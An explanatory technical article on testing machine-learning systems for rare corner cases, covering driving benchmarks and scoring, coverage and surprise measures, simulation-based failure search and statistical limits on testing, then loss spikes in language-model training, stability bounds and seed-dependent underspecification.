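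*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, assembled a dataset of rare situations. Waymo sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris. Rules based on automatic labels then picked out difficult cases, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, and a language model searched for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, these steps left 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. The finished dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

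The 0.03% is the combined share of all the selected situations, so any one kind is much rarer. The selection also favours situations that someone could describe in a rule or a search request. A later paper, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), welcomes such releases but argues that the data reflects where companies operate, which sensors they use and what they can publish.

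Scoring a model on rare situations is difficult because there may be several good responses. If a lane is blocked, a car could wait or go around. Waymo's reviewers therefore rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's planned path receives a rating s if it stays close enough to the path with that rating, and otherwise

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the deviation divided by the permitted distance, taken in whichever direction, sideways or lengthwise, gives the larger ratio. For a car at 40 km/h or more, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre. A plan that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The calculation uses the best result among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

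In 2025 the best model that Xu and colleagues discuss scored 7.986 on the hidden test set. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.135, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The system that achieved it adjusts how much a driving model's written reasoning influences the path it plans. In November, *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86 for a model trained without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

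*Poutine* (2025) reports that the drives Waymo recorded score 8.13 on the same measure. That figure probably comes from an easier set of scenes, because an early version of the Poutine model scored 8.12 on those scenes and only 7.91 on the hidden test. So by this measure, the best models now appear to drive at least as well as the recorded cars.

A good average score is less reassuring than it sounds, because the scoring limits the penalty for a disastrous plan. Xu and colleagues show a scene in which all three rated paths turn left and the model turns right, yet it still scores 4. A model that averages 8.35 on 95 scenes and scores 4 on another five because of such errors still averages 8.13 overall.

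Wagner and colleagues report weaker results on their KITScenes LongTail dataset, which contains 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The scoring compares each plan with several reference manoeuvres, and a score between 3 and 5 means that the plan ignores the driving instruction or has the wrong speed. Alpamayo 2, a model trained for driving, did best with an average of 5.06. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, scored 4.05. None of the models had trained on this dataset, which may explain part of the difference from Waymo's test.

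Many recent driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, but Wagner and colleagues found that searching this text would be an unreliable way to find failures. The stated and planned actions disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For example, a model might write that it will slow down for a closed lane and then plan to continue at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the stated action was usually the better one, so a team that checked only the text would miss many failures.

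### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to measure how much of the model the tests exercise. In ordinary software, engineers measure how many lines or branches of a program run during testing, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that never runs. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks. A neuron is a unit that computes a number, called its activation, from the outputs of other units. Engineers choose a threshold and count the neurons whose activation exceeds it for at least one test input. If they count 700 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 70%.

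The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak because a line of code often does one identifiable thing, while a neuron usually contributes to many answers. A fault may also lie in how strongly several neurons respond together. For example, glare on a wet runway could cause the model to make an error through neurons that earlier tests had all activated, so adding the image to the test set would not increase coverage.

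In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards certain answers. Aiming for high coverage could therefore make tests worse.

When EASA's researchers applied neuron coverage to a network that finds lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, the result depended heavily on the threshold for counting a pattern detector as active. At 0.1, almost all the pattern detectors in a middle layer were active. At 0.55, most of the first half of the network was inactive, and at 0.85 only three pattern detectors in the last layer responded. The researchers recommend comparing several thresholds.

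They also took the pattern as a hint that the network had learned a robust representation of the task. This is hard to accept because, by the project's own count, the test set contained only three photographs. The version of the network trained with more data was not available, so they could not repeat the analysis on it.

Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, compares a new input with the training data instead of counting active neurons. In one version for classifiers, engineers record the activations for the new input and find the closest training example of the category that the model predicted. They call the distance between them a. They then measure the distance b from that training example to the closest one of any other category. The surprise is

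a / b

If a runway image is 6 units from the nearest training image of a runway, and that training image is 3 units from the nearest one without a runway, the new image's surprise is 6/3, or 2. An image 1 unit from the same training image has a surprise of about 0.33. A team can look for highly surprising images or choose test images that range from familiar to surprising.

This makes surprise adequacy more useful for selecting individual images, but it relies on the network's own representations and can therefore miss the network's errors. If the network represents a wet taxiway in low sun almost exactly as it represents a runway, the surprise will be low and the image will not be selected, even though the network's answer is wrong.

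### Trying data measures on aviation examples

The MLEAP project also tested whether such methods can show that a data set is complete, meaning that it covers the ODD, and representative, meaning that it reflects the ODD's distribution. Besides the lightning photographs, the researchers used images of dents in aircraft, recordings of air traffic control, and the tables behind ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones.

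Some measures failed simple checks. One method compares two data sets and returns a score, which should be 1.0 if they are identical. When EASA's researchers gave it two copies of the same three speech recordings, it returned 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 on successive runs. The software that converted speech into numbers gave a different result each time it processed the same recording. Other converters did not have this fault, but the scores still varied between runs. Comparing two sets of three recordings also took ten minutes.

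Other measures of completeness gave conflicting results. There were only 28 training photographs of lightning damage, so the researchers created 20 altered copies of each. When they plotted the images along the two directions in which the images varied most, the copies filled many gaps, which suggested that the data had become more complete. But an analysis of the information in each image did not support this, because adding the copies did not increase the images' complexity. An altered photograph of damage from one lightning strike does not show what damage from another would look like, so the fuller plot is weak evidence that the data cover more kinds of damage.

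A third method relies on expert judgement from the start. For ACAS Xu, the researchers decided which values would be realistic and checked the data against them. They set a minimum speed of 30 feet per second and rated the data as inadequate, partly because some intruding aircraft had a speed of zero. An expert thinking of hovering helicopters would probably have accepted those cases. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the rules only to demonstrate the method.

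They conclude that no method they tried is sufficient alone and that all require rigorous expert analysis. They recommend using the ODD to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing. This seems sensible, but the result depends on who does the analysis, and the project did not measure how much different experts would agree.

### Searching in simulation

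Recordings contain only what has already happened, but in a simulator, engineers can change the conditions until the system fails. They first need a numerical measure of how close it came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. A search program runs a scenario, changes the pedestrian's speed or when they step out, and keeps the changes that reduce the gap. If the gap reaches zero, the program has found a collision.

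*Requirements-driven Test Generation* combines this search with covering arrays. The array supplies combinations of discrete parameters, such as a vehicle's type and colour, and the search then varies continuous ones, such as speed. The array is useful because changing one colour to another gives a step-by-step search little guidance on where to look next.

A careless search for test cases mostly finds collisions that no driver could avoid, such as a person stepping out two metres in front of a car at 50 km/h. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore requires critical test cases to be ones the vehicle should be able to handle. It also notes that random routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently, so testers also need to select rare road layouts deliberately.

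Adaptive stress testing extends the search to sequences of disturbances. Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied it in 2015 to ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A search algorithm chooses a disturbance at each moment, such as a turn by the other aircraft, and receives a reward if a near-collision follows. It loses points for improbable disturbances, usually in proportion to the logarithm of their probability. Suppose one extreme gust with a probability of one in a billion causes a failure, and so do three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the gusts are independent, the sequence has a probability of one in a million, so it scores higher than the single gust, which is a thousand times less likely.

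This helps engineers decide what to repair first, but it doesn't tell them how often the system fails, because the search deliberately heads for trouble. To estimate the rate they can use importance sampling, which tests rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ F(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here F(x) is 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of x in the ODD, q(x) is its probability in the test, and the sum runs over all n tests.

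In the runway example, low sun and rain occur together in 0.5% of images. The team runs 1,000 simulated tests, half of them with this combination. Each of these 500 tests has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. If the model fails on 50 of them and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.01/1,000, or 0.05%. With ordinary random sampling, the team would expect only five images of the combination in 1,000 tests and would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

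The accuracy of the estimate depends on which conditions are chosen for emphasis. Each of the other 500 tests has a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99, so one failure among them would add about 0.2 percentage points, four times the original estimate. The method also requires the probabilities of conditions in the ODD, which few specifications contain in full. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing an ODD with a probabilistic model, since no one can list every driving situation.

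A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. That would require formal proof, which is practical only for some models and properties. If a simulator models glare or tyre grip incorrectly, it may also produce failures that wouldn't happen on the road, or miss ones that would.

### Generated scenes and scenarios

Newer simulators use neural networks to make their images more realistic. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives and produces new camera images when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, so a model that drifts slightly to the left must then deal with the view from there. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between their scores for fixed plans and results in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next, so a good plan for one moment is only a moderate guide to how the rest of the drive will go.

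*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reports results from 300 10-second scenes in the AlpaSim driving simulator. The improved system completed 262 scenes without leaving the road or causing a front or side collision, compared with 252 for the same model with its default settings. It caused seven such collisions instead of 13, but still failed in about one scene in eight.

Researchers also generate rare scenes to train on. *OpenLongTail* (2026) creates artificial views from several cameras, adds them to real recordings of unusual events and tests the retrained model in AlpaSim. Models trained on two of the mixtures it compares had average scores of 0.736 and 0.748, but both had a collision rate of 5.6%. For both, the rate was 12.5% at complex intersections and 0% for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. One collision in eight scenes would give a rate of 12.5%. If the categories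 are that small, the zeros are not strong evidence of safety.

A generated scene can also be wrong in ways that a recording cannot. A cyclist might change shape between images, or a car might pass through a barrier, and a model's failure there would not count against it. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore includes validity among the features it uses to assess a set of generated tests, along with the interaction between road users, the level of risk and the type of failure. It then combines the coverage of single features with the coverage of selected pairs:

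Cov = α · (coverage of single features) + (1 − α) · (coverage of pairs)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. The pairs matter because a test set may include both cyclists and high-risk encounters but no high-risk encounter with a cyclist. Combined coverage can still be high when many pairs are missing. For example, if every individual feature is present but only 60% of the pairs are, coverage with α = 0.5 is 80%.

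### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a team runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 runway approaches without a failure, the rule of three lets the team say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. One failure in those 1,000 approaches would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

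The rule shows why random testing is inefficient for corner cases. To show that the model fails on less than 1% of images with low sun and rain, the team must test it on 300 such images without a failure. If 0.5% of images show these conditions, the team would have to collect about 60,000 random images to get 300. The images must also be independent, so the team can't use 300 frames from one approach.

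Road traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because they would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of causing none.

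A test that allows for some deaths requires even more driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites more than 11 billion miles for a significance level of 95% and a power of 80%, where power is the probability that the test will succeed if the car is safer by the assumed margin. Companies can reach conclusions sooner by counting injuries or minor crashes, which are more common, but they must then assume that these predict deaths.

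The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. When engineers change the model, the earlier miles no longer count directly as evidence about the new version. This matters more if there are many kinds of dangerous event, because the team can't easily find and fix them one by one. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety, has argued that road traffic may have a heavy tail, with a very large number of kinds that are each extremely rare.

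Compare two invented worlds in which surprises that defeat the car are equally common overall:

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Frequency of all kinds together | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100,000 miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different kinds among them | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
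| Share of the danger left after fixing them | Almost none | About 99.9% |

In both worlds, the team has logged and fixed about 100 failures. It then runs 30,000 simulated variations of them without another failure, so the rule of three puts the failure rate on such variations below one in 10,000. This result is some evidence of safety on the road in the world with few kinds of failure. In the world with many, the tests cover only about 0.1% of the kinds that matter, and every 100,000 miles the car still encounters an unexpected situation it can't handle.

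The rule is correct in both cases, but it applies only to the mix of situations the tests came from. In the second world, if the company drove the repaired car for another 300,000 miles on public roads, it could expect three new failures, which would show that the repairs had achieved almost nothing.

Engineers can get an earlier indication by counting how many kinds of surprise they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides this number by the total number of surprises to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. If 95 of 100 logged surprises are of kinds seen only once, that estimated chance is 95%. If most are repeats, testing has found most of the kinds of surprise that occur in this mix of roads and weather, though a new city could produce others.

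## How can unusual examples make training unstable?

Teams usually add the corner cases they find to the training data, where a few unusual examples can have a disproportionate effect. They can skew the finished model towards fitting them, and some inputs disrupt the training calculation itself. Having too few unusual examples is also a problem, because the data then don't determine how the model behaves in rare conditions, so its behaviour there depends on chance.

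### How far one example can move the model

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, showed how to turn the stability of a learning algorithm into a limit on its error with new data. The notion of theirs that later work uses most is uniform stability. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapt it to algorithms that involve chance. An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any example z,

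E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

A(S) is the model trained on S, and f(A(S); z) is its loss on z. The expectation averages over the random choices made in training.

This limits the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones. If an algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, its expected gap is at most ε. A training image and a new image from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the expected loss on the new image equals the expected loss on the training image after the team swaps it out and retrains. By definition, that swap changes the loss by at most ε.

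An average over all possible training sets is of limited use to a team that has only one. The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* give a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, for a loss between 0 and M and an algorithm with stability α:

gap ≤ α + (αn + M) · √((2/n) · ln(1/δ))

With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, a stability of 0.0001 limits the gap to about 0.05. A stability of 0.01 gives a limit of about 2.5, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Mathematicians have since improved the formula, and according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the stability parameter now only needs to shrink faster than logarithmically as the data set grows.

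Hardt and colleagues calculated ε for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. At each step the method picks an example or a small batch and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters the opposite way, by a distance that depends on the step size, or learning rate. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), no gradient is longer than L, gradients change at a rate of at most β, and no step size α_t exceeds 2/β, then after T steps

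ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. Most of the time both runs pick a shared example, and under these conditions the step can't move them further apart. With probability 1/n they pick the example that differs, which adds at most 2α_t·L to the distance between them. If L is 1 and the step size is 0.01, one pass through 10,000 examples gives ε = 0.02, and ten passes give 0.2.

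The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker result for non-convex losses. It requires small steps, and the number of steps can grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. The limit also depends on the worst possible data. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that uniform stability ignores the distribution the data come from, so it may miss cases where a model generalises much better. EASA's MLEAP project lists misunderstood generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls, because some measures based on the size of a network's parameters are negatively correlated with generalisation.

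For unusual examples, the important quantity is L, the upper limit on gradient length. An ordinary image that the model already handles well has a short gradient, but L must be at least as large as the longest gradient, which may well come from a corrupted image or a wrong label. The effects of replacing several examples can also add up. If ε is 0.02, replacing thirty images of low sun and rain could change the loss on another such image by as much as 0.6.

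### A line through five points

A fit with two parameters illustrates the effect. Suppose engineers want a straight line that converts a sensor reading x into a distance y, and the true relation is y = x. They take five measurements, but someone types the last distance as 15 instead of 5, which makes that point a statistical outlier.

Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The mean of x is 3 and the mean of y is 5, so

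slope = Σ(x − 3)(y − 5) / Σ(x − 3)² = 30/10 = 3

The line is now y = 3x − 4, so one wrong value out of five has tripled the slope. The other four points still lie on y = x, but the new line passes through only one of them.

A robust loss such as the Huber loss reduces this effect. For an error r, the Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| ≤ 1 and |r| − 1/2 otherwise. A point's pull on the line therefore stops growing once its error reaches 1 in size, whereas under least squares it keeps growing in proportion to the error. The best line for these data under the Huber loss is y = 1.5x − 1.

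| x | Recorded y | Least squares | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 6.5 |

If the typist had entered 150, least squares would have produced y = 30x − 58, while the Huber line would not have changed.

An outlier's effect also depends on its position. The same typing error at x = 3 would have raised the least-squares line by 2 without changing its slope. The Huber loss offers little protection against an extreme x, because a point's pull on the slope is its capped error multiplied by x. Recording x as 50 instead of 5 could still tilt the line.

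Deleting the point with the largest error is not a safe alternative, because the least-squares line misses both the wrong point and the correct point at x = 4 by the same amount, 4. The engineers might also be mistaken about the typing error. If the sensor does behave differently near the end of its range, 15 is the only correct measurement of that behaviour, and the Huber line is off by 8.5 at x = 5, while the least-squares line is off by only 4.

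### How an extreme input disrupts a training step

Least squares solves for the best line directly, but training a neural network adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and one extreme input can ruin a step. For example, the model ŷ = wx has a single parameter, whose correct value is w = 1. The loss is (wx − y)²/2, so the gradient is (wx − y)·x. Suppose training has reached w = 0.9 with a step size of 0.01.

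At w = 0.9, an ordinary example with x = 5 and y = 5 has a gradient of −2.5 and moves w to 0.925. If a unit error changes x to 500 while y stays at 5, the prediction is 450, the gradient is 222,500 and w moves to about −2,224. The loss on the next ordinary example is then very large. Each ordinary step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the model needs about 35 of them to return to where it was. On a graph of the loss, this appears as a sudden peak followed by a recovery, which researchers call a loss spike.

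Gradient clipping limits the damage. Engineers choose a maximum length c and shorten any longer gradient to it:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

With c = 5, the corrupted example moves w only from 0.9 to 0.85, and two or three ordinary steps repair that. But the step still goes in the wrong direction, and clipping will not stop many examples with the same unit error from damaging the model.

### Loss spikes from degenerate text

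Large language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually followed. They train on far too many texts for people to read, and some of these texts contain long stretches of repetition.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Mellum 2, a language model focused on program code. Its developers traced two loss spikes at the very start of training to sequences with very few different tokens, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times. They then removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens, or 1% of its length.

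Repetition probably does harm because the gradient contributions of repeated tokens point in similar directions and add up. In ordinary text, the contributions of individual tokens point in many directions and partly cancel out. The sum of 8,192 contributions of equal length would be only about 90 times as long as one of them if they pointed in random directions, but 8,192 times as long if they all pointed the same way. Later in training, a model can predict repeated text easily, so repetition lowers the loss instead of raising it. Mellum 2's training data also contained exact duplicates of some passages at regular positions, which caused 16 small dips in the loss per phase. The dips did no measurable harm, so the developers left the duplicates in.

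*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open language model OLMo 2, reports that batches where spikes occurred often contained long repeated sequences. The developers removed every document in which a string of one to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and set the training program to ignore any such sequences that remained. The number of gradient spikes fell clearly, though not to zero.

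Repetitive sequences did not always cause spikes. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. The same sequence also appeared in batches without any spike. The filter did not affect the slow growth in gradient length, which the team associated with more frequent spikes, so the team also changed the network's design and starting values.

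*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes in a chemistry model that its developers could not trace to any particular example. Training did not recover from these spikes by itself, but the developers never saw them in networks with fewer than ten layers.

### Spikes that depend on the state of the model

The best-known evidence that data are only part of the cause comes from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team saw roughly 20 spikes. After each one, the team went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had preceded the spike. In a separate test, the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike occurred.

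*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, gives a more detailed record of loss spikes. It counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 267 spikes in the first phase of training, including 184 on stretches that the developers later discarded by going back to a checkpoint.

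Near step 199,555 of that phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of roughly 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 18 to one in 66 million. The system restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. When the engineers went back to step 196,000 instead, training passed that point without a spike. About a thousand steps later, the system ran into trouble again and restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one helped.

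The spike probably needed both a particular batch and a model in a vulnerable state. The repeated failures at one step suggest that the data mattered. But if the replays used the same batches in the same order, as they normally would, the run that got through step 199,538 used the same data as the runs that failed. In that case, it must have got through because 3,500 steps of retraining had produced a slightly different model at step 199,500.

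Part of that state belongs to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Most language models train with Adam or a variant, which divides each gradient g by the square root of a running average v of earlier squared gradients:

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Suppose the gradients for one parameter have long been around 0.01, so v, the running average of their squares, is 0.0001. An unusual batch then produces a gradient of 1. With β₂ = 0.999, v rises only to 0.0011, and g/√v is about 30 instead of the usual value of about 1. This leaves out momentum, a second running average that softens the jump. With β₂ = 0.95, v adapts faster and the ratio is about 4.5. The same batch would have done little harm if gradients had recently been large.

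Experiments suggest that this running average contributes to loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a small language model, and before each one the average had been decaying at a rate close to β₂. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

Loss spikes can also occur without unusual examples. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a case with two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. If training starts where this loss curves steeply, a step size of 0.95 overshoots the minimum, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps before training settles in a flatter region. Filtering the data could not prevent this spike. It is not yet known whether spikes in large models arise this way.

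### What the remedies achieve

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few bad examples cause loss spikes. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters at high learning rates, which make spikes more common. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall. Skipping whole batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike.

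They also looked at the worst prediction during one spike. The text ended in "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", completing the rare word "Commandery". The model's loss on that token was 610, but it fell to 12.7 when the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma. The word's rarity does not seem to fully explain the high loss, because other small changes to the text also brought it back to normal. Chen and colleagues conclude that such spikes stem from the model's parameters or the optimiser's state as well as from the data. An adjustable scaling factor in the network's normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs they compared.

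The same researchers studied a slower failure, in which training seems to go well for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. This failure depends on rounding of the outputs that a model converts into probabilities. These outputs can drift far from zero, partly because the Adam optimizer treats rare and common tokens differently. In a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so the outputs −1,025 and −1,024 both round to −1,024, and probabilities of 27% and 73% become 50% each. At the highest learning rate tested, all five runs failed when the final layer used this format, and none of five failed when it used 32-bit numbers.

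Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in K2-Horizon's first phase but did not prevent the spikes. One reason may be that clipping limits the gradient before Adam rescales it, so a small gradient can still lead to a large step. Gradient size also gave little warning, rising clearly only in the last ten steps before a spike. Training went more smoothly for a much smaller model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports clipping on 0.16% of steps after the initial phase, and only two batches in the entire run exceeded the limit at which the system skips the next five updates.

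Gradient spikes are also more frequent with some clipping methods than with others. *CAST* (2026) counts the steps on which the gradient norm was more than twice its recent median. Over 4,500 steps, its own method had one such spike, and two competing methods had six and 75.

When a batch contains corner cases, skipping it may discard rare but correct data. To address this, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a method used to train the Ling language models, which skips the update when a spike is detected but returns the examples at random later in training. This makes sense if the spike comes from the combination of the batch and the state of training at that moment, because the same examples will probably be harmless a few thousand steps later.

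Many loss spikes do no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found practically the same loss on held-out data. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes such narrow spikes from wide ones, which can push a model's test results close to random guessing. Test results can also drop without a spike in the loss. The score of one of the smaller K2-Horizon models on a general knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next.

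### When the data do not settle the answer

Training can also run smoothly yet produce a model that behaves unpredictably on rare inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If these models behave differently on other inputs, the test score can't show which of them training has produced.

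In the runway example, a model might find the runway by its painted markings or by the contrast between dark asphalt and grass. Both rules work in dry weather, but they fail in different conditions because rain darkens the grass and glare hides the paint. 50 images out of 10,000 may be too few to favour one rule over the other. The rule the model learns can then depend on the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

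D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also adapted BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, to ImageNet 30 times, with different seeds and starting values for the new part. They then stress-tested the models on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

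| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much as on ordinary images. A copy's score on ordinary images also barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

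However, the averages in the table fall by much more than the copies differ from one another. Changing the contrast lowered BiT's average by 40 percentage points, while the choice of seed moved the result by about two. Underspecification explains why one copy is worse than another, but all copies shared most of the loss, which needs another explanation, such as a lack of similar images in training.

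The medical results are similar but rest on less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from training, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 such images. The accuracy of ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. This extra variation was hard to attribute to small samples for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the result exploratory.

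### Evidence since 2020

Later work has found larger differences between seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times to 460 hours of clear recordings of people reading aloud. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest.

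All six versions started from the same parameters, so the differences came from the training process. Most of the variation remained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. The most likely remaining cause is the order of the examples, though the researchers did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

Seeds also affect formal guarantees. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change can alter the model's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.057% for accuracy and 28.9% for this share.

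Training many copies and keeping the one that does best on a stress test would work for the digits, because copies that did well on one half of the inputs also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. It would be less reliable for images of frost on Mars, where the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a copy that did best on one set of images could easily be mediocre on the next.

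*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that relying on a single model in medicine exposes some patients to predictions that depend on the random seed. It cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong, so models with 95% accuracy would disagree on about one patient in twenty. The rule is only approximate, as the copies of ResNet-50 were wrong on 24% of ordinary images but disagreed on 16%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends comparing the individual predictions of equally accurate models and combining them by voting or averaging. Voting reduces the influence of any one seed, but it can't supply information missing from the training data.

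### Removing odd examples or learning them

These problems need opposite treatments. Removing odd examples makes training steadier, but it also leaves the model with fewer rare examples, which makes it depend more on its random seed. The 50 images of low sun and rain and the images with wrong labels are both likely to have high losses, large gradients and few close neighbours in the data, so a filter that removes one group will probably remove much of the other.

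Vitaly Feldman gave a mathematical reason for keeping such examples in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He considers data made up of many kinds of input, most of them rare. If a kind appears only once in the training set, the algorithm has no way to determine whether that example is an error or the only example of a real kind. Suppose that 1,000 kinds appear once each among 10,000 training images, and that each makes up one in 20,000 of all inputs, so that together they account for 5% of future inputs. If learning the single examples instead of ignoring them reduces the model's failure rate on these inputs from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy rises by two percentage points. Learning an isolated error does less harm, because few future inputs will resemble it.

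Feldman defines memorisation as the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. For an algorithm that is uniformly stable with a small ε, this difference must be small, because changing one training example can't change the loss much on any input, including the example itself. This guarantee limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also prevents the model from learning a kind of input from a single correctly labelled image.

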